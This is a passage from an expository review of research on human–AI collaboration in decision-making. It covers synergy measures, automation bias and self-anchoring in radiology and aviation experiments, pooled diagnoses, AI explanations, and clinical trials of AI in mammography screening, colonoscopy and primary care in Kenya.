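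The version published in September 2026 is more cautious. Its title, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, no longer calls learning crucial. The conclusion in the first version was that explanations help only when people get feedback, and the later version replaces "only" with "mainly".

Useful feedback can also be hard to get outside a laboratory. After a colonoscopy, a pathologist can identify a growth that the doctor removed, but usually no one can tell the doctor about a polyp that both the doctor and the program missed.

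### Ordering stock with a language model

In a classroom experiment, people working with a language model did achieve synergy. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants played a game in which they ordered clothing to stock. They lost sales if they ordered too little and paid for storage if they ordered too much. A standard formula calculated a recommended order from past demand. The score is profit as a share of what a player would earn by meeting all demand with nothing left over.

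| Who placed the orders | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula | 0.376 |
| Person who saw the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model that received the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Person who saw both recommendations and the model's reasoning | 0.534 |
| Language model, with guidance from a person every four rounds | 0.464 |

Baek and colleagues calculate that people who saw both recommendations scored about 10% more than the better of two benchmarks, the person without the language model and the language model without a person. The "human alone" still had the formula's help, so the experiment shows what a person and a language model add to each other when both already have a formula.

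The participants seem to have added knowledge of the situation. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock on its way, and the language model did not always detect the mistake. Participants often ordered more than the model recommended. Their knowledge helped only when they placed the orders themselves, since those who only gave the model occasional guidance did no better than the model alone.

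An average like this can look like synergy even if no individual achieves it. For example, half the players might score 40 alone and the other half 60, while the machine scores 50. If the weaker players copy the machine and the stronger ones ignore it, the average rises to 55. That is higher than the machine's score and the players' average alone, which are both 50, but no player has beaten both the machine and their own score alone.

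To rule this out, the researchers had to compare different people, because nobody played the same game twice. For each player without the language model, they took the higher of the player's score and the model's, then compared the spread of these scores with that of players who had the model's help. If 70% of the first group were at or below a certain score and only 30% of the second group were, at least 40% of people must have gained. By this method, at least 30% to 60% of players, depending on the game, would do better with the model than either they or the model would alone. Others may have done worse, and the average gain for an individual was clearly above zero in only one of the three games.

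This task had two features that the earlier evidence associates with synergy. The participants and the language model were almost equally good, and players saw the demand after each order before placing the next. The experiment did not vary either feature, so it can't show how much they contributed.

### Pooling answers instead of giving advice

Another way to combine people and machines is to pool their separate answers by formula. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), mentioned in the previous section, did this with medical diagnoses. The study used 40,762 responses from physicians to 2,133 written cases. Each response was a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed five diagnoses for the same cases.

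A computer first matched different names for the same disease. It then gave each diagnosis 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, weighted by how accurate the source had been on other cases, and added up the points across lists. If a doctor and two models each put first a disease the others didn't list, and all three put pneumonia second, pneumonia would win by 1.5 points to 1, assuming equal weights.

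Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. Adding even one physician to a model improved the result, because physicians and models made different mistakes. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, an individual physician included it 30–38% of the time. Groups of several physicians and several models did best. The study used written cases, not real patients, and did not look at treatment, as the researchers acknowledge in a Max Planck summary. The models are now several generations old.

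Nobody in this study saw anyone else's answer, which is a large part of why pooling can work when advice does not. If three people each have an 80% chance of being right and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. The vote does not require any member to recognise whose answer is best, a skill that advice depends on and that people often lack.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used ten existing datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos, to compare giving a person a machine's advice with an alternative method. In the alternative, a person and a machine answer separately. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the machine's answer breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this method was more accurate than advising one person, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

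The difference came from disagreements. Applying their average rates to 1,000 cases gives roughly the following.

| Disagreements | Cases | Right after advice | Right after a tiebreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine right, first person wrong | 210 | 71 | 149 |
| Machine wrong, first person right | 130 | 104 | 61 |
| Total | 340 | 175 | 210 |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answers, which protected them from wrong advice but wasted most of the right advice. The second person had no earlier answer to defend, and chose the machine's answer much more often when it was right. The tiebreak did worse when the machine was wrong, probably because those cases were often hard for people too. It still did better overall because the machine was right 77% of the time.

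The comparison somewhat favours the tiebreak, which can use two people while advice uses only one. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The researchers calculated the results from answers people had already given, so they did not test how a clinic would manage the extra work. A tiebreak also depends on people being able to do the task. On fake hotel reviews, where people in one dataset were right only 51% of the time, it did worse than some forms of advice with explanations.

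Pooling judgments also improves accuracy less when people make the same mistakes. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports a cancer-diagnosis experiment in which individuals without AI were right 67.8% of the time and majority votes 70.5%. If people's mistakes had been unrelated, the votes would have been right 75.6% of the time.

### Is the better member the right standard?

The argument for requiring synergy is that without it, one might as well use the better member alone, which assumes that either member can be used alone. The maker of GI Genius is not allowed to sell it as a replacement for the doctor's judgement, so a hospital can choose only between a doctor with the program and a doctor without it. Augmentation is the relevant measure for that choice. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this for settings where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

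A single accuracy score can also hide how serious the mistakes are. Suppose a machine alone makes ten mistakes in 1,000 cases, three of them severe, while the pair makes 14, one of them severe. If a severe mistake does as much harm as 20 minor ones, the machine's mistakes add up to 67 units of harm and the pair's to 33, so the pair is safer even though it is less accurate.

A product meant to save time can be worthwhile without improving accuracy. If a clinician writes equally good notes in half the time, a comparison of accuracy won't show the benefit. But the time spent checking the machine's work also has to be counted. Wang and colleagues combined three studies that measured time and found that using a language model took 0.4 minutes longer on average, with an interval from about four minutes saved to five minutes lost.

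Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object to treating synergy, which they call complementarity, as the gold standard. They point out that a poor doctor and a poor program can achieve it by being slightly less bad together than either is alone. A doctor who always follows a perfect program would be completely reliable, but the pair could not achieve synergy because nobody can improve on the program. Researchers can also establish synergy only once they know the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the program about the next patient.

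They propose treating past synergy as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside evidence such as testing under realistic conditions, staff training and monitoring after updates. They also want to weigh any gain against its cost:

net gain = (error of the better member − error of the pair) − *λ* × cost.

Here *λ* is the smallest reduction in error that an institution would accept for each extra unit of time or other resources. If the pair reduces the error rate from 14% to 12% but needs three extra minutes per case, that is enough for a clinic that requires half a percentage point per minute, but not for one that requires a full point. Ferrario and colleagues give the example of a forensic laboratory where an examiner and a voice-recognition tool usually agree. Consulting further might improve accuracy slightly, but the examiner would have to document every step for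 court, which could delay hearings.

They advise regulators not to make synergy a legal requirement, since organisations might then pursue a narrow yes-or-no target and neglect the rest. This seems right, but their broader standard has a weakness. An institution that chooses its own *λ* and decides how to weight each kind of evidence can justify almost any product, whereas a product can clearly fail the comparison with the better member.

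Testing a machine alone is useful even where it isn't allowed to act alone. The knee radiologists in the previous section improved slightly with the machine's help, which would look like a modest success to anyone who didn't know that the machine did better alone.

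## Experiments on how machine advice changes human errors

A person using a machine's advice may do worse than the machine alone because they stopped looking for themselves, followed bad advice, ignored good advice, or misjudged how much the advice added to what they already knew. The average score doesn't show which of these happened, but researchers can separate them by controlling the advice people receive and comparing their answers with and without it.

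### False alerts and missing alerts

In an experiment published in 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a simple flight simulator to test how automated advice changes people's errors. Skitka's report to NASA gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching some gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers told this group that the gauges and map were always right but the aid was not.

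The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. It gave no alert for six events and a wrong instruction for another six. Failing to act because the machine gave no alert is an error of omission, and following a wrong instruction is an error of commission.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 71.9 | 83.0 |
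| Gave no alert | 6 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Total | 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow, so their total counts the last six events as correct. Students with the aid gained about 11 correct responses but lost about two to errors of omission and four to errors of commission. They missed 41% of the events for which the aid gave no alert, compared with 3% in the other group, and followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Overall, they did about as well as the aid would have done alone.

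The students who used the aid guessed on average that it detected 81% of events, when it detected 94%, so excessive trust in it doesn't explain these errors. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots also made errors of commission. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulator study in which pilots received a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, although they later wrote that the warning alone was not enough evidence.

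A program that leaves a cancer unmarked can cause the person reading the scan to miss it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a July 2026 study in which ten readers examined 60 mammograms, first without AI and then with it six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers detected fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On healthy images that the AI falsely marked, however, readers made fewer false alarms with the AI than without it.

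Eye tracking showed that readers' eyes paused slightly less often on the images with missed cancers, at 0.44 pauses per second instead of 0.47. This change seems too small to explain such a large drop in detection. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and taken the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists made many errors of commission, meaning that they followed wrong advice. The 27 participants rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 20% of the time and very experienced readers 46% of the time. Both groups were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right.

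### An algorithm that reads the same X-ray

Experiments that deliberately give people wrong advice show how often they follow it, but not how well they use a real program. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each possible finding, the radiologists estimated the probability that it was present and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

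There were four conditions. Radiologists saw the X-ray alone, the X-ray with an algorithm's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the algorithm used. The researchers ran the experiment in three ways:

- 159 radiologists read 15 patients in each condition and never saw the same patient twice;
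- 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient;
- 35 read 50 patients first without the algorithm and then with it.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The main analysis covered two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

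The algorithm was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their estimates and the algorithm's by 18%, but did not improve their accuracy on average, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

Although the algorithm had no effect on average, it helped when it predicted with confidence that a finding was absent and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that a finding was absent.

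To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to each radiologist's estimates with and without the algorithm. It uses odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

log(final odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(strength of the algorithm's evidence).

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the algorithm's prediction is when the finding is present than when it is absent. A perfect reasoner would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would count only what the algorithm added to their own information. The estimates were 0.88 for *d* and 0.26 for *b*, so the radiologists gave the algorithm some weight, but much less than their own judgement, which resembles self-anchoring.

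Underweighting alone can't explain why the algorithm sometimes did harm, because someone who moves too little in the right direction is no worse off than before. The formula fitted best when the researchers assumed that radiologists also treated the algorithm's prediction as independent of their own, even though both came from the same image.

### Counting the same shadow twice

Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others. Multiplying the odds by nine gives 9 to 9, or a probability of 50%. The algorithm then also gives 50%, based on the same shadow.

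| How the radiologist treats the prediction | Odds multiplied by | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| As the same evidence | 1 | 50% |
| As independent evidence, with full weight | 9 | 90% |
| As independent evidence, with a weight of 0.26 | 9^0.26 ≈ 1.8 | 64% |

The right answer is 50%, because the algorithm has added no new evidence. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice, as those in the experiment did, ends up at 64% even after giving the algorithm too little weight. But if the algorithm had based its 50% on separate evidence, the right answer would have been 90%, and the same radiologist's 64% would have been too low. Underweighting the algorithm therefore doesn't correct for double-counting, because new evidence needs more weight than repeated evidence.

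The example also shows how an uncertain prediction can do harm. A prediction of 50% is well above the 10% rate of pneumonia among patients, so a radiologist who treats it as new evidence becomes more suspicious. In the experiment, radiologists on average raised their estimates when the algorithm gave a probability between 20% and 60%, although combining the information correctly would have lowered them.

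Another possible explanation is that fear of being sued makes radiologists willing to raise an estimate but not to lower it. Agarwal and colleagues reject this because the radiologists did lower their estimates when the algorithm was confident that a finding was absent. Their own explanation depends on the assumption that the formula reasonably describes how radiologists think. It also describes an average, and about 48% of the radiologists did better with the algorithm.

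A separate fact-checking experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), suggests that people underweight advice more because they are overconfident in their own judgement than because they distrust the AI. Showing people how often they are wrong may therefore reduce this underweighting more than convincing them that the AI is reliable.

Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports Moehring's suggestion that developers could train a program on information the person isn't already using, which might reduce double-counting. Such a program might be less accurate alone but more useful to a radiologist.

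### Wrong labels that survived the evidence

Radiologists often don't find out whether they were right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with 223 physicians that tested whether immediate feedback would help physicians notice a machine's mistakes. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered.

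The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues report the following averages.

| | Effective drug | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
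| Treated, "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, "less sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians' own choices made it harder for them to see that the useless drug didn't work. The average physician gave it to about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 of them recover, but gave it to only 11 of the others and saw about eight recover. The recovery rates were about the same, but the first group produced twice as many apparent successes. To discover that the drug had no effect, physicians had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, and they had left only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

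Feedback may not be enough to teach people when to trust a machine. The physicians got an answer after every decision, but the labels influenced which evidence they collected. To check such labels, a hospital would need to compare treated and untreated patients in both groups, because a doctor's impressions could just reflect which patients the doctor chose to treat.

The experiments do not show that physicians trust a label more because it comes from an AI, because no participants saw labels from a person or patients without labels. In the first experiment, the physicians' opinions of the AI's reliability did not predict how differently they treated the two groups of patients. The physicians also had no medical knowledge they could use to question the labels, unlike a doctor treating a familiar disease.

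### Explanations can help both right and wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. The explanations, which are meant to help people judge whether advice is sound, did not increase the benefit of working with the AI.

More recent results with a language model fit this. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students chose drugs for 15 written cases each, before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The model was right 73% of the time, and the students had scored 62% on a separate test without it. Adding explanations to the advice raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The explanations reduced self-anchoring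 but increased automation bias.

Because the advice was right 73% of the time, explanations raised average accuracy by about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). If those effects stayed the same, explanations would help on average with any model that was right more than 44% of the time. But able students who were suitably unsure of themselves had a small net loss, because they gained 3.6 points from explanations of right advice and lost 12.4 from explanations of wrong advice.

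AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which a visual explanation gave better results. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with an AI's ratings, 30% of which the researchers had secretly shifted by one category. The radiologists followed about 35% of the altered ratings, but only about 18% when they also saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. With heatmaps, they were right on 90.1% of the unaltered cases, up from 86.2% without any AI, so they had not simply learned to ignore the AI.

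The heatmaps therefore reduced automation bias with no sign of a large increase in self-anchoring, possibly because a radiologist can check a heatmap against the image, whereas a fluent paragraph about a drug offers less to check. However, the readers saw the heatmaps last, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI tool for skin conditions. Persuasive explanations made laypeople trust the tool whether or not it was right. The effect was much weaker among people with clinical training.

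### Showing how confident the machine is

The experiments show little sign that displaying a machine's confidence reduces automation bias or self-anchoring. In principle it could reduce both if the confidence matched the machine's accuracy, because people would know which advice to question. In Khanna and colleagues' study, some students saw a single recommendation, while others saw the AI's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. Explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy by 3.1 points with a single recommendation and by 6.6 points with probabilities. The researchers suggest that a convincing explanation removes the doubt that the probabilities were meant to convey.

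The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment also saw probabilities, and uncertain predictions still made them less accurate. The experiment had no comparison group that saw only a yes or no, which might have reduced accuracy more. In the fact-checking experiment, people made less effort when the AI was confident. This saves time if the AI is right, but makes its confident mistakes less likely to be caught.

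### Making people think first

Designers can also use cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three versions, in which people had to answer before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so users may turn them off in a real product.

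Giving their own rating first did little to stop the breast radiologists from adopting the AI's altered ratings. Without heatmaps, they followed 36% of the altered ratings when they saw the AI's rating first, and changed to the altered rating in 34% of cases when they had already given their own. Khanna and colleagues' students all answered before seeing the AI's answer, and most still gave the AI more weight than its accuracy justified.

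Making people commit to an answer may also increase self-anchoring, which could partly explain why the knee radiologists described earlier rejected so much of the right advice. An experiment that measures only how often people follow wrong advice would miss this problem.

In a second simulator experiment that Skitka describes, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction as a reminder to check the machine did not reduce errors, and neither did having a second crew member. Students who learned about errors of omission and commission beforehand followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they did not make fewer omissions. Double-checking an instruction on the screen is easier than remembering to look for problems when no alert appears. The EU's requirement that overseers remain aware of automation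 bias might therefore help more with false alerts than with missing ones.

### Withholding advice on some cases

If uncertain advice does harm, a program could withhold it. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested this on two-choice questions that a program had deferred to people, and on which its answers were no better than chance. People were right 58.4% of the time when told nothing about the program, and 61.9% of the time when told only that it had deferred. Across the conditions, showing the program's answer lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

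When a machine withholds its answer on a case, the person has no advice to follow or reject, so neither automation bias nor self-anchoring can occur. But the advice also can't correct the person's errors, so withholding it makes sense only where it would do more harm than good.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated how a clinic could best divide its X-rays, from the performance they had measured. If missing a disease does enough harm, radiologists should handle about half the cases, most of them without seeing the algorithm's prediction, and the algorithm should decide the rest alone. Even where seeing the predictions most clearly improved radiologists' accuracy, the algorithm alone did better than radiologists who saw them. If radiologists correctly combined the predictions with their own information, many more cases should go to a radiologist with the algorithm's help.

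The fact-checking experiment led to a slightly different policy, in which the AI would again decide the cases it was confident about, but people would see its predictions on the others. Showing these predictions added almost nothing to accuracy, so whether to hide uncertain advice probably depends on the task.

A program could also give advice without always explaining it. Khanna and colleagues estimate that explaining only the advice with the highest confidence would achieve 70% of the best possible benefit, compared with 52% for explaining everything. They calculated this from their results and did not test such a program on students.

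### Rare failures, real stakes and habit

Most of these experiments contained far more machine errors than people would meet at work. The aid in Skitka's experiment failed 12 times in 67 minutes, and Dratsch and colleagues' simulated AI was wrong on 12 of the last 40 mammograms. If a screening program missed one cancer in every 2,000 images, a radiologist who read 100 images a week would meet such a miss about once every 20 weeks, and probably wouldn't learn of it at the time. Researchers use high error rates because they would otherwise need thousands of readings to observe a few mistakes, but people may follow wrong advice at a different rate when it is this rare.

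People could become less careful about checking a machine's work as its errors become rarer. According to Wharton Human AI Research, Wharton professor Gérard Cachon argues that as a machine improves, each check is less likely to find an error, so employers have to pay more to motivate careful checking. Total errors could still fall, because the machine would make fewer.

The consequences of a real decision are also hard to reproduce. Agarwal and colleagues randomly offered some radiologists a chance to win a $120 bonus for accuracy, which did not significantly change the results. But a bonus is a poor substitute for responsibility for a patient, and these patients had already received their care. *Do as AI say*, an experiment on chest X-rays, used only eight cases so that enough physicians would finish it. Its web-based task also left out the conversations in which doctors normally exchange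 information about a patient.

Short experiments reveal little about long-term habits. Dratsch and colleagues gave participants ten correct suggestions to build trust, but a radiologist in practice might see thousands before the program's first serious mistake. Over several months, the radiologist could learn which cancers the program tends to miss, or could gradually stop looking for them.

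## Randomised trials in clinics and hospitals

In trials in working clinics, unlike in most laboratory experiments, the machine fails as often as it does in normal use, staff have their usual workload, and researchers can follow what happens to patients. These trials have tested different ways of combining people and machines and measured different outcomes, so a good result in one does not contradict a poor result in another.

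| Setting | Arrangement | Compared with | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, Sweden | Sorting, plus marks after the radiologist's first look | Two radiologists without AI | Cancers that appear between screenings |
| Colonoscopy | Advice shown at once | Doctor without the program | Patients in whom the doctor finds an adenoma |
| Primary care, Kenya | Safety net | Same record system without alerts | Treatment failure within 14 days |
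| Primary care, Nigeria | Person first, then advice | The same worker's plan before advice | Errors, harm and test results |
| Rheumatology, Germany and Norway | Person first, then advice | Doctors with their usual resources | Correct first diagnosis |

The last two are not strictly trials of patient care, because the advice in the Nigerian trial never affected anyone's treatment and the rheumatology trial used written cases.

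### One radiologist or two

Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. The MASAI trial tested whether a program could identify the mammograms that need only one reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

1. A program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score.
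2. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that scored 10.
3. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists had instructions to read the images first and turn the marks on at the end.
4. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, they had instructions to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
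5. They could refer a difficult case to a meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

A radiologist normally needs a reason to recall a woman, but the fourth step made recall the default for these examinations, and the radiologist needed a reason to decide otherwise. A person still made the final decision in every case.

A computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to standard double reading. The same 16 radiologists read examinations from both groups, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's to read.

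| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 per 1,000 for two radiologists without AI. The number of false alarms was almost the same, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. They may have saved less than 44% of their reading time, however, because a reading with AI scores and marks to check could take longer than one without.

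This result is better than the laboratory experiments might suggest. In the study of ten mammogram readers in the previous section, readers missed far more cancers when the AI had left them unmarked. Some MASAI radiologists may have made the same mistake, particularly on low-scoring examinations that nobody else would read. If so, the new procedure caught more additional cancers than it lost this way. The instruction to look before turning on the marks may have helped, but the trial tested the whole procedure, so it can't show which part made the difference.

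### What non-inferiority means

A screening programme can find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening that did not detect them and before the next round, or within two years if no further round is due. Some are cancers that the radiologists overlooked, while others grew quickly after a mammogram that showed no sign of cancer.

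*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (82 cancers) and 1.76 per 1,000 with two radiologists (93 cancers). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

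The researchers had decided in advance to treat the AI procedure as non-inferior, meaning not unacceptably worse, if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The procedure narrowly met this criterion, with a confidence interval from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. That range corresponds to between about six fewer and about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

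The whole confidence interval would have had to lie below 1 to show that the AI procedure was better at preventing interval cancers. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reported that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. That is the trial's best single estimate, but a difference of 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women could easily be due to chance. The non-inferiority result is still useful, because a health service that is short of radiologists needs some assurance that saving their time won't do harm, but doesn't need AI to find more cancers than two radiologists would.

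Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening detected, was higher with AI, at 80.5% (338 of 420) compared with 73.8% (262 of 355) with two radiologists. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists did not recall for further tests, was 98.5% in both groups.

Most of the gain in sensitivity came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, because there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The AI group therefore had 65 more known cancers, even though random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number to begin with. Some of the difference may be chance. Some cancers undetected in the other group were probably still growing and would be found at the next screening. Others might never have caused any trouble, in which case finding similar cancers in the AI group was overdiagnosis and led to treatment the women didn't need.

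The types of cancer give some reassurance about this. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of those were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes, so earlier treatment might help. The other 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into surrounding tissue. About half were high-grade, the kind more likely to become invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest grade. But *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the three MASAI analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

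MASAI had no group in which the program worked alone, so it can't show synergy in the strict sense. It compared two teams, and the one with the program did at least as well with far fewer readings. Nearly all the mammograms were taken in one region on one make of X-ray machine, and interpreted by radiologists who read thousands of examinations a year. A clinic with less experienced readers might benefit more from the program's marks, or take a greater risk by relying on a single reader.

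### More small polyps

Colonoscopy trials usually measure the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a type of polyp that can turn into cancer). *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises two randomised trials of programs that outline polyps on the live video.

| Trial and measure | Without program | With program |
|---|---|---|
| Repici and colleagues, 685 patients: any adenoma | 40.4% | 54.8% |
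| Adenoma of 5 mm or less | 26.5% | 33.7% |
| Adenoma of 6 to 9 mm | 5.8% | 10.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, 1,058 patients: any adenoma | 20.3% | 29.1% |

These gains are large for a program that only outlines possible polyps. They show that many doctors overlook polyps that are visible on the screen, and that the program can help correct this. The doctors knew when the program was on, though, and some may have searched more carefully as a result.

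The benefit to patients is harder to judge because the gain was concentrated in adenomas smaller than 10 mm, most of which never become cancer. Doctors normally remove the adenomas they find, so more patients have one removed. Each removal takes time, creates a sample for the laboratory and carries a small risk of bleeding. It may also lead the doctor to schedule the next colonoscopy sooner. Removal is well worth it for patients whose adenomas would have become cancer, but the others go through it without benefit.

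Neither trial measured how many patients later developed or died of bowel cancer, and both were too small to show whether the program changed those numbers. If 5 in 1,000 patients would develop bowel cancer in the ten years after a colonoscopy, and the program prevented a fifth of these cancers, a trial with 340 patients in each group would expect about 1.7 cancers without the program and 1.4 with it. Such a trial could not distinguish this difference from chance, although preventing a fifth of these cancers would matter a great deal across a whole country.

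The adenoma detection rate therefore gives weaker evidence than the count of interval cancers in MASAI. It shows that the program changes what doctors find, but the effect on cancer still has to be inferred.

### Treatment failures in Kenya

AI Consult is a program that checks clinical officers' notes at Penda Health's clinics. Its job is less well defined than looking for polyps, because it has to comment on anything from a cough to a pregnancy. Agweyu and colleagues tested whether it improved patients' health.

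The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the program. They randomised officers instead of patients because an officer could have applied what they learned from the program to patients they later treated without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians decided whether treatment had failed. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and harm from a missed diagnosis or an unsuitable prescription.

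Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the program (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). On these raw figures, patients did very slightly worse with the program, and the odds ratio was about 1.08. The odds ratio is the odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) with the program, divided by the odds without it. For rare events, it is close to the ratio of the two percentages.

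In the main analysis, which adjusted for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the program (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish any benefit.

### Why adjustment reversed the direction

Agweyu and colleagues don't explain why the raw and adjusted figures differ in direction. It may be because the two groups, though similar in age, sex and diagnosis, were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw an officer with the program and 24 saw one without it. The corresponding numbers were 90 and 585 at Pipeline, and 1,088 and 401 at Zimmerman, the busiest clinic.

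If treatment failed more often at the clinics where most patients saw an officer who had the program, the program would look worse than it was. The invented figures below show how this can happen.

| | Failures without program | Failures with program |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with mostly mild cases | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic with many serious cases | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
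| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) |

The program reduces failures at both clinics but appears to increase them overall, because three-quarters of its patients were at the clinic with serious cases. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for the clinic removes the problem by comparing patients within each clinic. Adjusting for the officer also matters, since an officer who saw many patients could otherwise have too much influence on the total.

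Random assignment normally prevents such imbalances, but it works best with large numbers. The trial had thousands of patients but assigned only 103 officers, with only a few in each clinic.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate of the program's effect. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics also favoured the program, but this agreement is not strong support. The statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the estimates would tend to agree even if some clinics had too few failures to show whether the program helped. The result changed direction with adjustment and could still be due to chance, so it is not a sound basis for telling patients that the program will help them.

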